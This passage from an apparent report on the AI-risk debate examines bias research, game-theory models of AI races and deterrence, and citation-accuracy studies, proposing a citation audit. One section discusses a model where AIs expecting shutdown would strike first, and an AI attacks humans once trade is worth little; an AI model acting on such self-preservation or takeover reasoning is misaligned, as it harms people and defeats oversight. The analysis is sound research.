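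The bystander effect has needed more revision. In a 2011 meta-analysis covering more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that individuals help less when others are present, but found that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) then studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was *more* likely when more people were there. Yudkowsky had said that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively. The footage showed the opposite, although a street fight is a much clearer emergency than smoke under a door or a forecast about AI.

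Critics have disputed the meaning of the bird experiment since the 1990s. The survey also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, and the shares ran from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%." Someone who cares about the survival of the population could reasonably see little difference between those shares. Yudkowsky's chapter also cites a study in which people would pay four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the risk was 600 times greater. This supports the claim that people respond too little to large numbers, but not the claim that they ignore them.

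Yudkowsky's evidence for the planning fallacy comes mainly from students' predictions of when they would finish their own work. Records of real projects also support it. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than planned. Both kinds of evidence concern people's plans for their own projects, so they are weaker evidence about outsiders' predictions of when a whole industry will reach a milestone.

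The weakest result in the chapter is attitude polarization. Later studies rarely found it when they measured people's attitudes before and after they saw evidence. Yudkowsky supports it with an early version of Taber and Lodge's experiments, and concludes that more evidence may not bring biased people to agreement.

### What a diagnosis can show

Even if a bias replicates perfectly, finding it behind a belief may be only weak evidence that the belief is false. If a resourceful critic can find a plausible bias behind 95% of false beliefs and 90% of true ones, finding one should move an undecided person from 50% to only about 51% confident that the belief is false. Yudkowsky's list of biases is long, and most of them can be used against either side, so a critic with such a list will nearly always find one.

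A psychological diagnosis gives more reason to discount someone's authority than to reject their conclusion. A reader who gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance might hear that a respected scientist is alarmed. If the reader thinks such a scientist is three times as likely to be alarmed when the danger is real, the 30% should rise to 56%. If the reader then learns that status anxiety would have alarmed this scientist whether or not the danger was real, the alarm no longer counts as evidence, and the estimate should return to 30% but not fall below it. Likewise, learning that a skeptic is in denial removes the reassurance the skeptic's calm had provided, but doesn't make catastrophe more likely than it seemed before the reader heard from the skeptic.

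People rarely show that the person they accuse of a bias has it. The researchers Yudkowsky cites could check whether errors about causes of death correlated with newspaper coverage, because both can be measured. The podcast speaker who blamed status anxiety would need similar evidence, for instance that scientists with more status to lose are more alarmed than equally informed colleagues with less.

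Some diagnoses can be turned into objections that don't depend on anyone's motives. Yudkowsky notes that a person who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it contains) will naturally go on to list the doubtful details. Pinker's charge of anthropomorphism can become a question about whether training would give an AI a drive for power, even though it never evolved one. The charge of status anxiety can't be turned into such an objection, because a scientist's wounded pride has no bearing on what an AI would do.

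## Game theory: races, deterrence and cooperation

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can explain why companies or countries that fear advanced AI might build it anyway, without assuming that anyone is biased. People who want to slow AI down borrow it to argue that competition makes AI dangerous, while those who want to speed AI up borrow it to argue that slowing down is futile.

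### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a *stag hunt*, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

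*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a race that can be either game. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. If neither builds it, both get 0. A country that builds it and keeps control gets 1, and its rival gets −1. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Whoever finishes first loses control with probability *q*, a disaster for both countries.

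Suppose the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that it counts as −9. If *q* is 5%, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |

Building alone, for example, is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. Building is better in both columns, so both countries build and expect −0.45, when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *q* is 20%, the payoffs become:

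| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

Now a country whose rival pauses should pause too, so the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the switch to a stag hunt happens when the probability of disaster from racing, *q*, reaches 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10% when *k* is 9, and 1% when *k* is 99.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%." In this model, that is true only if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from doom, an assumption Ash didn't state.

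The post's title also claims too much, since the race in its own model *is* a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low enough. And a stag hunt doesn't guarantee a pause, because mutual building is stable too. With *q* at 20%, pausing is the better bet only if a country thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. The post is right that a greater fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But if losing counted as −10 instead of −1, the country would need to be 81% confident that its rival would pause, so fear of losing could still wreck an agreement.

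Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, find a similar switch. Let *A* be the payoff for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and *B* the payoff for coming second. Let *x* be a cautious country's chance of beating one that accelerates, and *c* the cost to both countries if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

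(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 30%, accelerating alone adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to a country's expected payoff, so mutual caution is stable if *c* is above 1.2. Abraham and colleagues state this condition clearly and list many assumptions that could change the result. But they name only one of the two games in their title, and in their summary they compare the cost with the whole first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*. By their formula, a cost of half that advantage is always enough to keep mutual caution stable, and a fifth is enough in this example.

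Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma," another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, a race would also make war and loss of control more likely.

Advocates of racing can answer that companies and countries plainly are racing. Grace (2026) replies in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show racing is in their interest. She imagines cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

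### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, or "enmity," measures how much teams mind losing, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

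Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ on average. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the team loses ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

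Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% |

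More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to neglect safety.

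These results depend on several assumptions:

- Caution always slows a team down.
- Complete safety is possible, so a team that chooses it never causes a disaster.
- Somebody always builds the AI, so the teams can't agree to wait.
- Teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what rivals do later.
- Losing is never worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other more than that, but leave them out.
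- All teams have the same enmity, maximize expected utility and expect their rivals to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues report how the risk changes with the number of teams, their enmity, their information and the importance of capability. But their graphs cover only enmities of 1 and 0.5, which means losing is at least half as bad as disaster. Anyone who thinks the disaster is human extinction would probably choose a much lower value, and the last column shows how far the risk then falls. A proponent could still defend the higher figures by arguing that the teams don't believe in the danger.

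Later writers are less careful when they cite the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists it among works arguing that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. The model shows that competing teams would make that trade, but it assumes that the trade is available, so it isn't evidence that caution slows anyone down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the model when warning that competition could loosen restraints, just after criticizing racing for promoting secrecy. In the model, secrecy about capabilities makes disaster less likely. This doesn't contradict the criticism, which is about public debate, but readers should know it.

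### Newer race models

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to stop racing toward superintelligence. Some of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. They say their model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, allows the loss from a disaster to exceed the gain from winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows this, because only the relative distances between payoffs matter. Winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −9 describes the same preferences as winning at 1, losing at 0.9 and disaster at 0, which is an enmity of 0.1 in that model. The new feature is the choice countries face between two policies, a pause with complete safety or a race with a 15% risk of disaster.

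Roussel and colleagues give formulas for when countries will race and when they will pause. Suppose two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small lead matters a lot (their "uncertainty" parameter is 0.1). Winning is worth 1. If the loss from a disaster is less than about 1.6, both countries race. If it is more than about 8.9, both pause. Between those figures, either outcome is stable. Roussel and colleagues are open about how the answer depends on the payoffs, and say that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. However, a country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, and when both pause, one of them still gets a safe superintelligence. That makes pausing more attractive than it would be under a real moratorium.

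By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe is. The difference depends largely on whether one side's restraint makes everyone safer. In the LessWrong model, a country whose rival is sure to build faces the same chance of disaster whether it builds or not, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful country might still win and prevent the disaster, so its choice depends on how large the disaster would be.

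Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the answer can also depend on market size. Above a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. Three AI labs race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, it would take 69 months and carry a 4% chance. Gan states that the 75% is an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and reruns the main calculation at 25%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit when the input is 75%, and 69% of the gap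 when it is 25%.

Gan also assumes a racing speed for the labs, then sets the strength of the contest so that this speed is in their interest. The model therefore can't be used to answer Grace's question of whether racing is in anyone's interest. Gan reports that no contest strength produces the assumed speed if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Most skeptics would put the chance lower, so they can learn little from these results about the race they think is happening.

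Newer models also reach different conclusions about secrecy from those of *Racing to the Precipice*. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none of them can then get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can't react at all. Someone who cites only one of these papers on secrecy is borrowing selectively, unless they also explain why its assumptions fit the real race best.

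### Repeated games and cooperation

People can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. This fails if the number of rounds is fixed and known, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end is unknown and players care enough about the future, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation, a result known as the *folk theorem*.

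Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends an AI race, so the race isn't an ordinary repeated game. In their model, with the same numbers as before and a *c* of 0.5, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round before AGI arrives, each country's payoff is 1 if both are cautious and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, permanent caution is worth 16 to a country and cheating about 14.2, so the threat deters cheating. If the chance is 50%, caution is worth 8 and cheating 8.1, so the threat fails. An advocate of cooperation who relies on the folk theorem therefore also has to argue that AGI isn't too close.

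Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets firms respond to each other over time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. In the equilibria they mainly study (situations in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy), both firms race when the risk is low and both show restraint when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. If racing adds five percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, for example, the firms are jointly better off with restraint only if racing brings a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

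This is awkward for a proponent who says both that the danger is enormous and that self-interested companies will inevitably race. The two claims are consistent only if something else explains the racing, such as companies underestimating the risk or being able to hide their work. Skeptics who think the risk is tiny should expect racing and have less reason to mind it.

Experiments also suggest that standard game theory, which predicts that self-interested players will never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, can underestimate cooperation. In 1995 David Sally pooled more than three decades of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, and found that people cooperated almost half the time, and much more often if they could talk first. But the participants mostly played for small sums, and someone willing to lose a few dollars to be fair might still refuse to give up a lead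 in military technology.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something closer to the AI case in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

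Fernández Domingos and Han's exploratory analyses of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, was weaker. It was barely significant in one of the full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment didn't test whether people act more safely when there is less competition. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

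Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to relations between humans and AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and AIs with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would expect the AIs to seize power, and the AIs would expect humans to shut them down, so each side would have a reason to strike first. They propose giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides can gain from trade as long as they stay at peace.

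Suppose peaceful trade is worth 3 a year to an AI, each later year counts for 90% of the one before, and a successful attack is worth 20. Peace is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the AI keeps trading. If the AI becomes so capable that trade with humans is worth only 1 a year, peace is worth 10 and the AI attacks. Anyone who uses this model to argue that rights make peace the better choice for an AI should say how much it would still gain from trading with people. Economists and Yudkowsky disagree about this in their dispute over comparative advantage.

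### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow from nuclear strategy instead. Under mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation deters countries from launching nuclear weapons. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage by rivals deters countries from trying to dominate the world with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centers, and says such a standoff could arise by default.

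One of Ash's objections to nuclear comparisons is that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, which leaves no time to retaliate. MAIM addresses this by having rivals strike before the AI is finished, but they would have to know how close it was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find this harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the strategic situation, but considers MAIM unlikely to be effective or stable as proposed. It says MAIM would need a recognizable level of progress at which rivals could still step in and prevent superintelligence.

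The payoffs also differ from those of nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country gains 10 if its secret AI project succeeds and loses 2 if rivals sabotage it. It will be deterred only if sabotage is more than 83% likely to succeed. Rivals with a 90% chance of detecting the project and a 90% chance of then stopping it would fall short, at 81%. If the loss were 990, as it might be for nuclear war, a 1% chance of incurring it would be enough to deter the country. Rivals could raise the loss by threatening war, but the country might not believe them.

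*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players can randomize. The harder problem for MAIM is whether peace is an equilibrium, which depends on numbers like those above.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They say countries would threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn those threats into deterrence. They may be right that countries would make such threats, but that doesn't show the threats would work.

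Proponents have criticized this proposal even though it came from their own side. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and some of the most detailed criticism comes from MIRI, which is at least as worried about extinction.

### Who gets to be irrational?

Most of these models assume rational players, which is easy to attack, so people could raise the objection only against models they dislike. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* nearly did this. They noticed that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm of doom, since the winner could shape the whole future, and that this would weaken the case for a stag hunt. They dismissed the problem because real decision-makers don't do that kind of utilitarian calculation. A few sentences later, they realized that decision-makers' not being utilitarian could also favor racing, because a leader who cares mainly about their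 own life might hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age.

If leaders can race by mistake, as Grace argues with her wooden horses, they can also fail to pause by mistake. Someone who uses her argument to explain the current race as a mistake can't then assume that rational self-interest will hold a moratorium together. Grace doesn't predict that it will. Roussel and colleagues do rely on self-interest, but they acknowledge that domestic politics and mistaken beliefs could change their results.

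An advocate of cooperation who cites Sally's results to show that people are kinder than game theory assumes should also consider evidence that people can be more reckless than it assumes. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, players were no more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%.

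## Citation audits and argument coding

People usually notice a misused theorem or game-theory model because the mistake is striking or because the other side made it, so collecting such cases can't show how often each camp gets borrowed findings wrong. Measuring that requires a *citation audit*, which samples citations and codes how accurately and how critically each one treats its source. Researchers have audited citations in medicine and ecology and have measured other aspects of the AI-risk debate, but none of the studies below audits the two camps' citations.

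### What researchers have measured about the debate

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed all 3,437 documents in the scholarly database OpenAlex that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk." It grouped them by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same references. Around a quarter of the publications in a typical year were about AI.

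This method doesn't separate proponents from skeptics. Three papers that criticize the case for extinction risk from AI were in the same cluster as the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. This is to be expected, because critics of an argument usually cite the same works as its defenders. The review also misses much of the debate because, as Jehn and colleagues point out, scholarly search engines don't cover the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people publish a lot of research on AI risk. Thornley's objection to the coherence argument and many of the replies to it appeared on forums like these, so an audit of journals alone wouldn't find them.

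Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, selected from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. But such chains linked only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

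Safety and ethics researchers aren't the same groups as proponents and skeptics. Roytburg and Miller's keywords for safety include "jailbreaking" and "interpretability," which people can study without expecting a catastrophe, and someone who works on biased hiring software may have no opinion about extinction. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture the influence that citations do. People can cite their opponents fairly without writing a paper with them.

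In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined citations between fields and found that AI research had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. But they studied AI research as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophe.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of what AI experts knew about safety research and what they believed about the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

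Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than disagreement with it. That may be true of some people, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the same fellowship program that funded the survey. They were both unusually familiar with the concepts and unusually worried, which could produce some of the correlation.

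The survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four passages and rated how convincing it was. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None argued that the risk was small, so Field couldn't test for asymmetric scrutiny by comparing how the same kind of person treats a welcome and an unwelcome argument.

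The paper also shows why auditors have to read more than abstracts. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it. Someone who quotes the abstract will repeat the mistake in good faith, and an auditor has to decide whether to count it against them.

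Koçak and colleagues' study of arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast comes closer to what an audit needs. The study, which found diagnoses of bias on both sides, used AI models to break each argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction, looking for premises that contradicted each other. A "root" disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any other.

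| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |

Speakers contradicted each other about facts only half as often as the number of facts they mentioned would suggest. But the coding has no category for disputes over whether a piece of evidence is good enough, so this result can't show that the camps accept each other's borrowed findings and argue only about what follows. When the models gave such a dispute a label outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues counted it as evaluative, alongside disagreements about what is good or bad. They acknowledge this limitation.

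The models also put disputes over transfer assumptions into different categories. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and skeptic, argued on the podcast that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that extinction allows no second chance. The models labeled this disagreement factual, though it is about whether the historical pattern carries over to AI. LeCun also compared making AI safe to improving jet engines over decades, while Yampolskiy compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. The models labeled that disagreement causal, though it too is about which comparison carries over.

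Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. That is good evidence that the models can extract arguments, but the students didn't check how the models classified disagreements.

None of these researchers checked borrowed findings against their sources to see whether they had been described fairly. Thornley did, in an appendix that quotes papers and posts claiming that theorems force capable agents to maximize expected utility. The appendix works as an informal audit, but it can't give an error rate because he collected only passages he thought were wrong. It also has no comparison group. If proponents misstated these theorems half the time, that would look unusually bad only if skeptics misstated, say, the theory of comparative advantage much less often.

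Thornley was also the only coder, and he had a thesis to defend. Under his rule, a summary that leaves out completeness is false. Shah, in reply, defended a looser rule under which such a summary may only be informal. Auditors would have to choose a rule before reading the passages, since the choice could change the error rate a great deal.

### Citation errors in other fields

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through 242 papers. The claim was that muscles in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce a protein called beta amyloid, and that this protein injures the muscles. He found that the claim had gained authority that the evidence didn't justify. Authors neglected papers that weakened it, which he calls *citation bias*. Papers with no data on the question repeated it, which he calls *amplification*.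 Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were fact, a form of what he calls *invention*. Greenberg found the same distortions in research grant applications.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) adds that four of the most authoritative papers came from one lab, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. A reader could easily have mistaken them for independent confirmation. The post itself makes a citation error by saying that the patients had Alzheimer's disease.

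The coherence argument has a similar history. A later post recommended Yudkowsky's essay as an account of established theorems but left out the caveat in the essay's footnote.

In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, researchers who questioned this type of lung surgery applied Greenberg's method to 51 studies of patients who had had it. They report that an article doubting the operation's effectiveness received only two citations in the network, and they call the pattern a "feeding frenzy of mutual citation amongst the believers." They may be right, but researchers who call the other side "believers" shouldn't also decide which citations are fair.

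Citation counts also can't show how many citations a paper deserved. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* compared 224 climate scientists with 224 people who dispute mainstream climate science, and found that the scientists had 17 times the citation authority. Good judgment about what to cite may explain part of such a gap. The study also notes that citations range from credit to outright dismissal, so auditors have to read the passages that contain them.

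Studies of *quotation error* check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals contain an error (95% confidence interval, 19.5% to 32.4%). About half of the errors were major. The lowest error rate in any of the studies was 6.7%. Authors who relied on an indirect source accounted for less than a sixth of the problems.

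The studies differ in how they define and count errors. *MyCites*, a proposal for flagging bad citations, gives an example from ecology in which researchers checked 306 citations. In 7.2% of them, the source didn't support the claim at all. In another 11.1%, a reader could have interpreted the source differently, sometimes as making the opposite point. The error rate is 7% or 18%, depending on whether the second group counts as errors. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* recalculates published error rates for medicine after reviewing the studies' designs. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) found 46 studies covering 32,000 quotations or references, so an audit of the AI debate could borrow methods from a large literature.

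People also leave out caveats they clearly should include. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that other researchers had tried to replicate. Only 12% of later citations of the papers that failed to replicate mentioned the failure. According to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*, these papers received an average of 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated.

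Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a more encouraging pattern in a larger sample of 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% drop in citations over 14 years. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had seen no change in the citation gap after failures became public, though a drop of that size could be hard to detect in their smaller sample. Either way, most people who cited a failed finding didn't mention the failed replication.

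Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own result has been misquoted. Their university, UC San Diego, reported in *A New Replication Crisis* that papers that replicate are cited "153 times less" than those that fail, meaning 153 fewer citations. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* then said that the failed papers were cited "over 150 times more often." By that ratio, if a paper that replicated had 100 citations, one that failed would have more than 15,000.

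These studies give a rough baseline for citation errors and missing caveats. Errors in a quarter of proponents' citations, or missing caveats in most of skeptics', would not be unusual, so the audit has to compare how each side cites welcome findings with how it cites unwelcome ones.

### How to design an audit

The auditors should choose the borrowed findings first and then search for people who cite them. If they started with well-known arguments, they would mostly get ones that critics had already attacked. They could take 40 findings, ten each from decision theory, economics, psychology and game theory. Half would be *alarming* findings, which proponents welcome, and half *reassuring*, which skeptics welcome.

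The auditors need to classify individual findings instead of whole papers, because one paper can contain some findings that proponents welcome and others that skeptics welcome. Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips, for example, include both kinds.

For each finding, the auditors would search journals, preprints, forums and newsletters, and randomly draw ten citations by proponents and ten by skeptics, for a total of 800 across all findings. A limit of two or three citations per author would keep a few prolific writers from dominating the sample.

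One group of coders would label each author a proponent or a skeptic using only the author's other writing, such as a published estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If they used the passage under study, they might label someone a skeptic because that person had criticized an alarming finding, which would make the result circular. They should leave out authors who fit neither camp or put them in a separate comparison group.

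**Coding the citations.** A different group would read each passage without the author's name or the place of publication, and answer these questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the description accurate? | Accurate, minor error, major error, or ambiguous |
| If there is an error, what does it do? | Makes the finding look stronger or weaker |
| Is there a caveat? | None, a vague one, or a specific one |
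| What is the caveat about? | The source result, its standing in its field, or its transfer to AI |
| Why does the author cite the finding? | As a premise, to argue against it, or in passing |

The last question matters because proponents may cite reassuring findings mainly to rebut them. A rebuttal nearly always contains a caveat, so the auditors should report results with and without rebuttals.

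The coders also need a rule about how much of a document to read. Chan and colleagues, for example, put their caveat about computing power in a different part of the paper from the estimates it affects. A coder who read only the passage with the estimates would record the caveat as missing, while one who read the whole paper might record a specific caveat. Reading the whole document is fairer to the author but makes it easier to guess the author's camp. To test the blinding, the auditors could ask coders to guess the camp after each passage. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

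Hiding the direction of the finding from coders is harder, because they can't judge whether a description is accurate without knowing the result. The best available coders may be specialists in the source field who don't follow the AI debate.

**Checking agreement.** Two people should code each citation independently. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

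κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree 85% of the time about whether a citation has a caveat, and each finds caveats in half the citations, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.70. If each finds caveats in only 12%, the share of citations that acknowledged a failed replication in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, chance agreement rises to 79%. The same 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.29, which is too low to rely on. Roytburg and Miller reported a κ of 0.925, but their coders only had to decide whether a paper was about AI safety or ethics, which is much easier than judging whether a caveat is specific.

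**The statistical model.** Let S be 1 if the author is a skeptic and 0 if the author is a proponent. Let R be 1 if the finding is reassuring and 0 if it is alarming. A simple model of the probability of a caveat is

P(caveat) = a + bS + cR + dSR + finding effect + author effect.

The finding effect accounts for some findings getting more caveats no matter who cites them, and the author effect accounts for some writers being more cautious than others. The number *d* measures how differently the two camps respond to the direction of a finding. If both camps apply the same standard when adding caveats, *d* is zero, even if one camp is more cautious overall or reassuring findings are weaker.

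**Finding omissions.** This audit would measure asymmetric scrutiny but would miss much selective import, because a finding that nobody cites leaves no passage to code. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives an example from a psychologist's own talks. For a year or two, the psychologist cited three twin studies showing a strong genetic effect on children's language problems but forgot a fourth that didn't, despite having worked with its authors. An auditor checking those three citations for accuracy might have found nothing wrong.

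To catch omissions, auditors need a list of what an author could have cited. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* offers a model. It examines reviews of whether low-fat and similar diets help heart patients, records which clinical trials each review cited, and tests whether the papers' classification was related to the pattern of citations. For AI, auditors could list the main findings on delegation or arms races and record which ones each article on the subject leaves out.

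### Which camp is more biased?

Suppose the auditors carry out the study and get these (invented) results:

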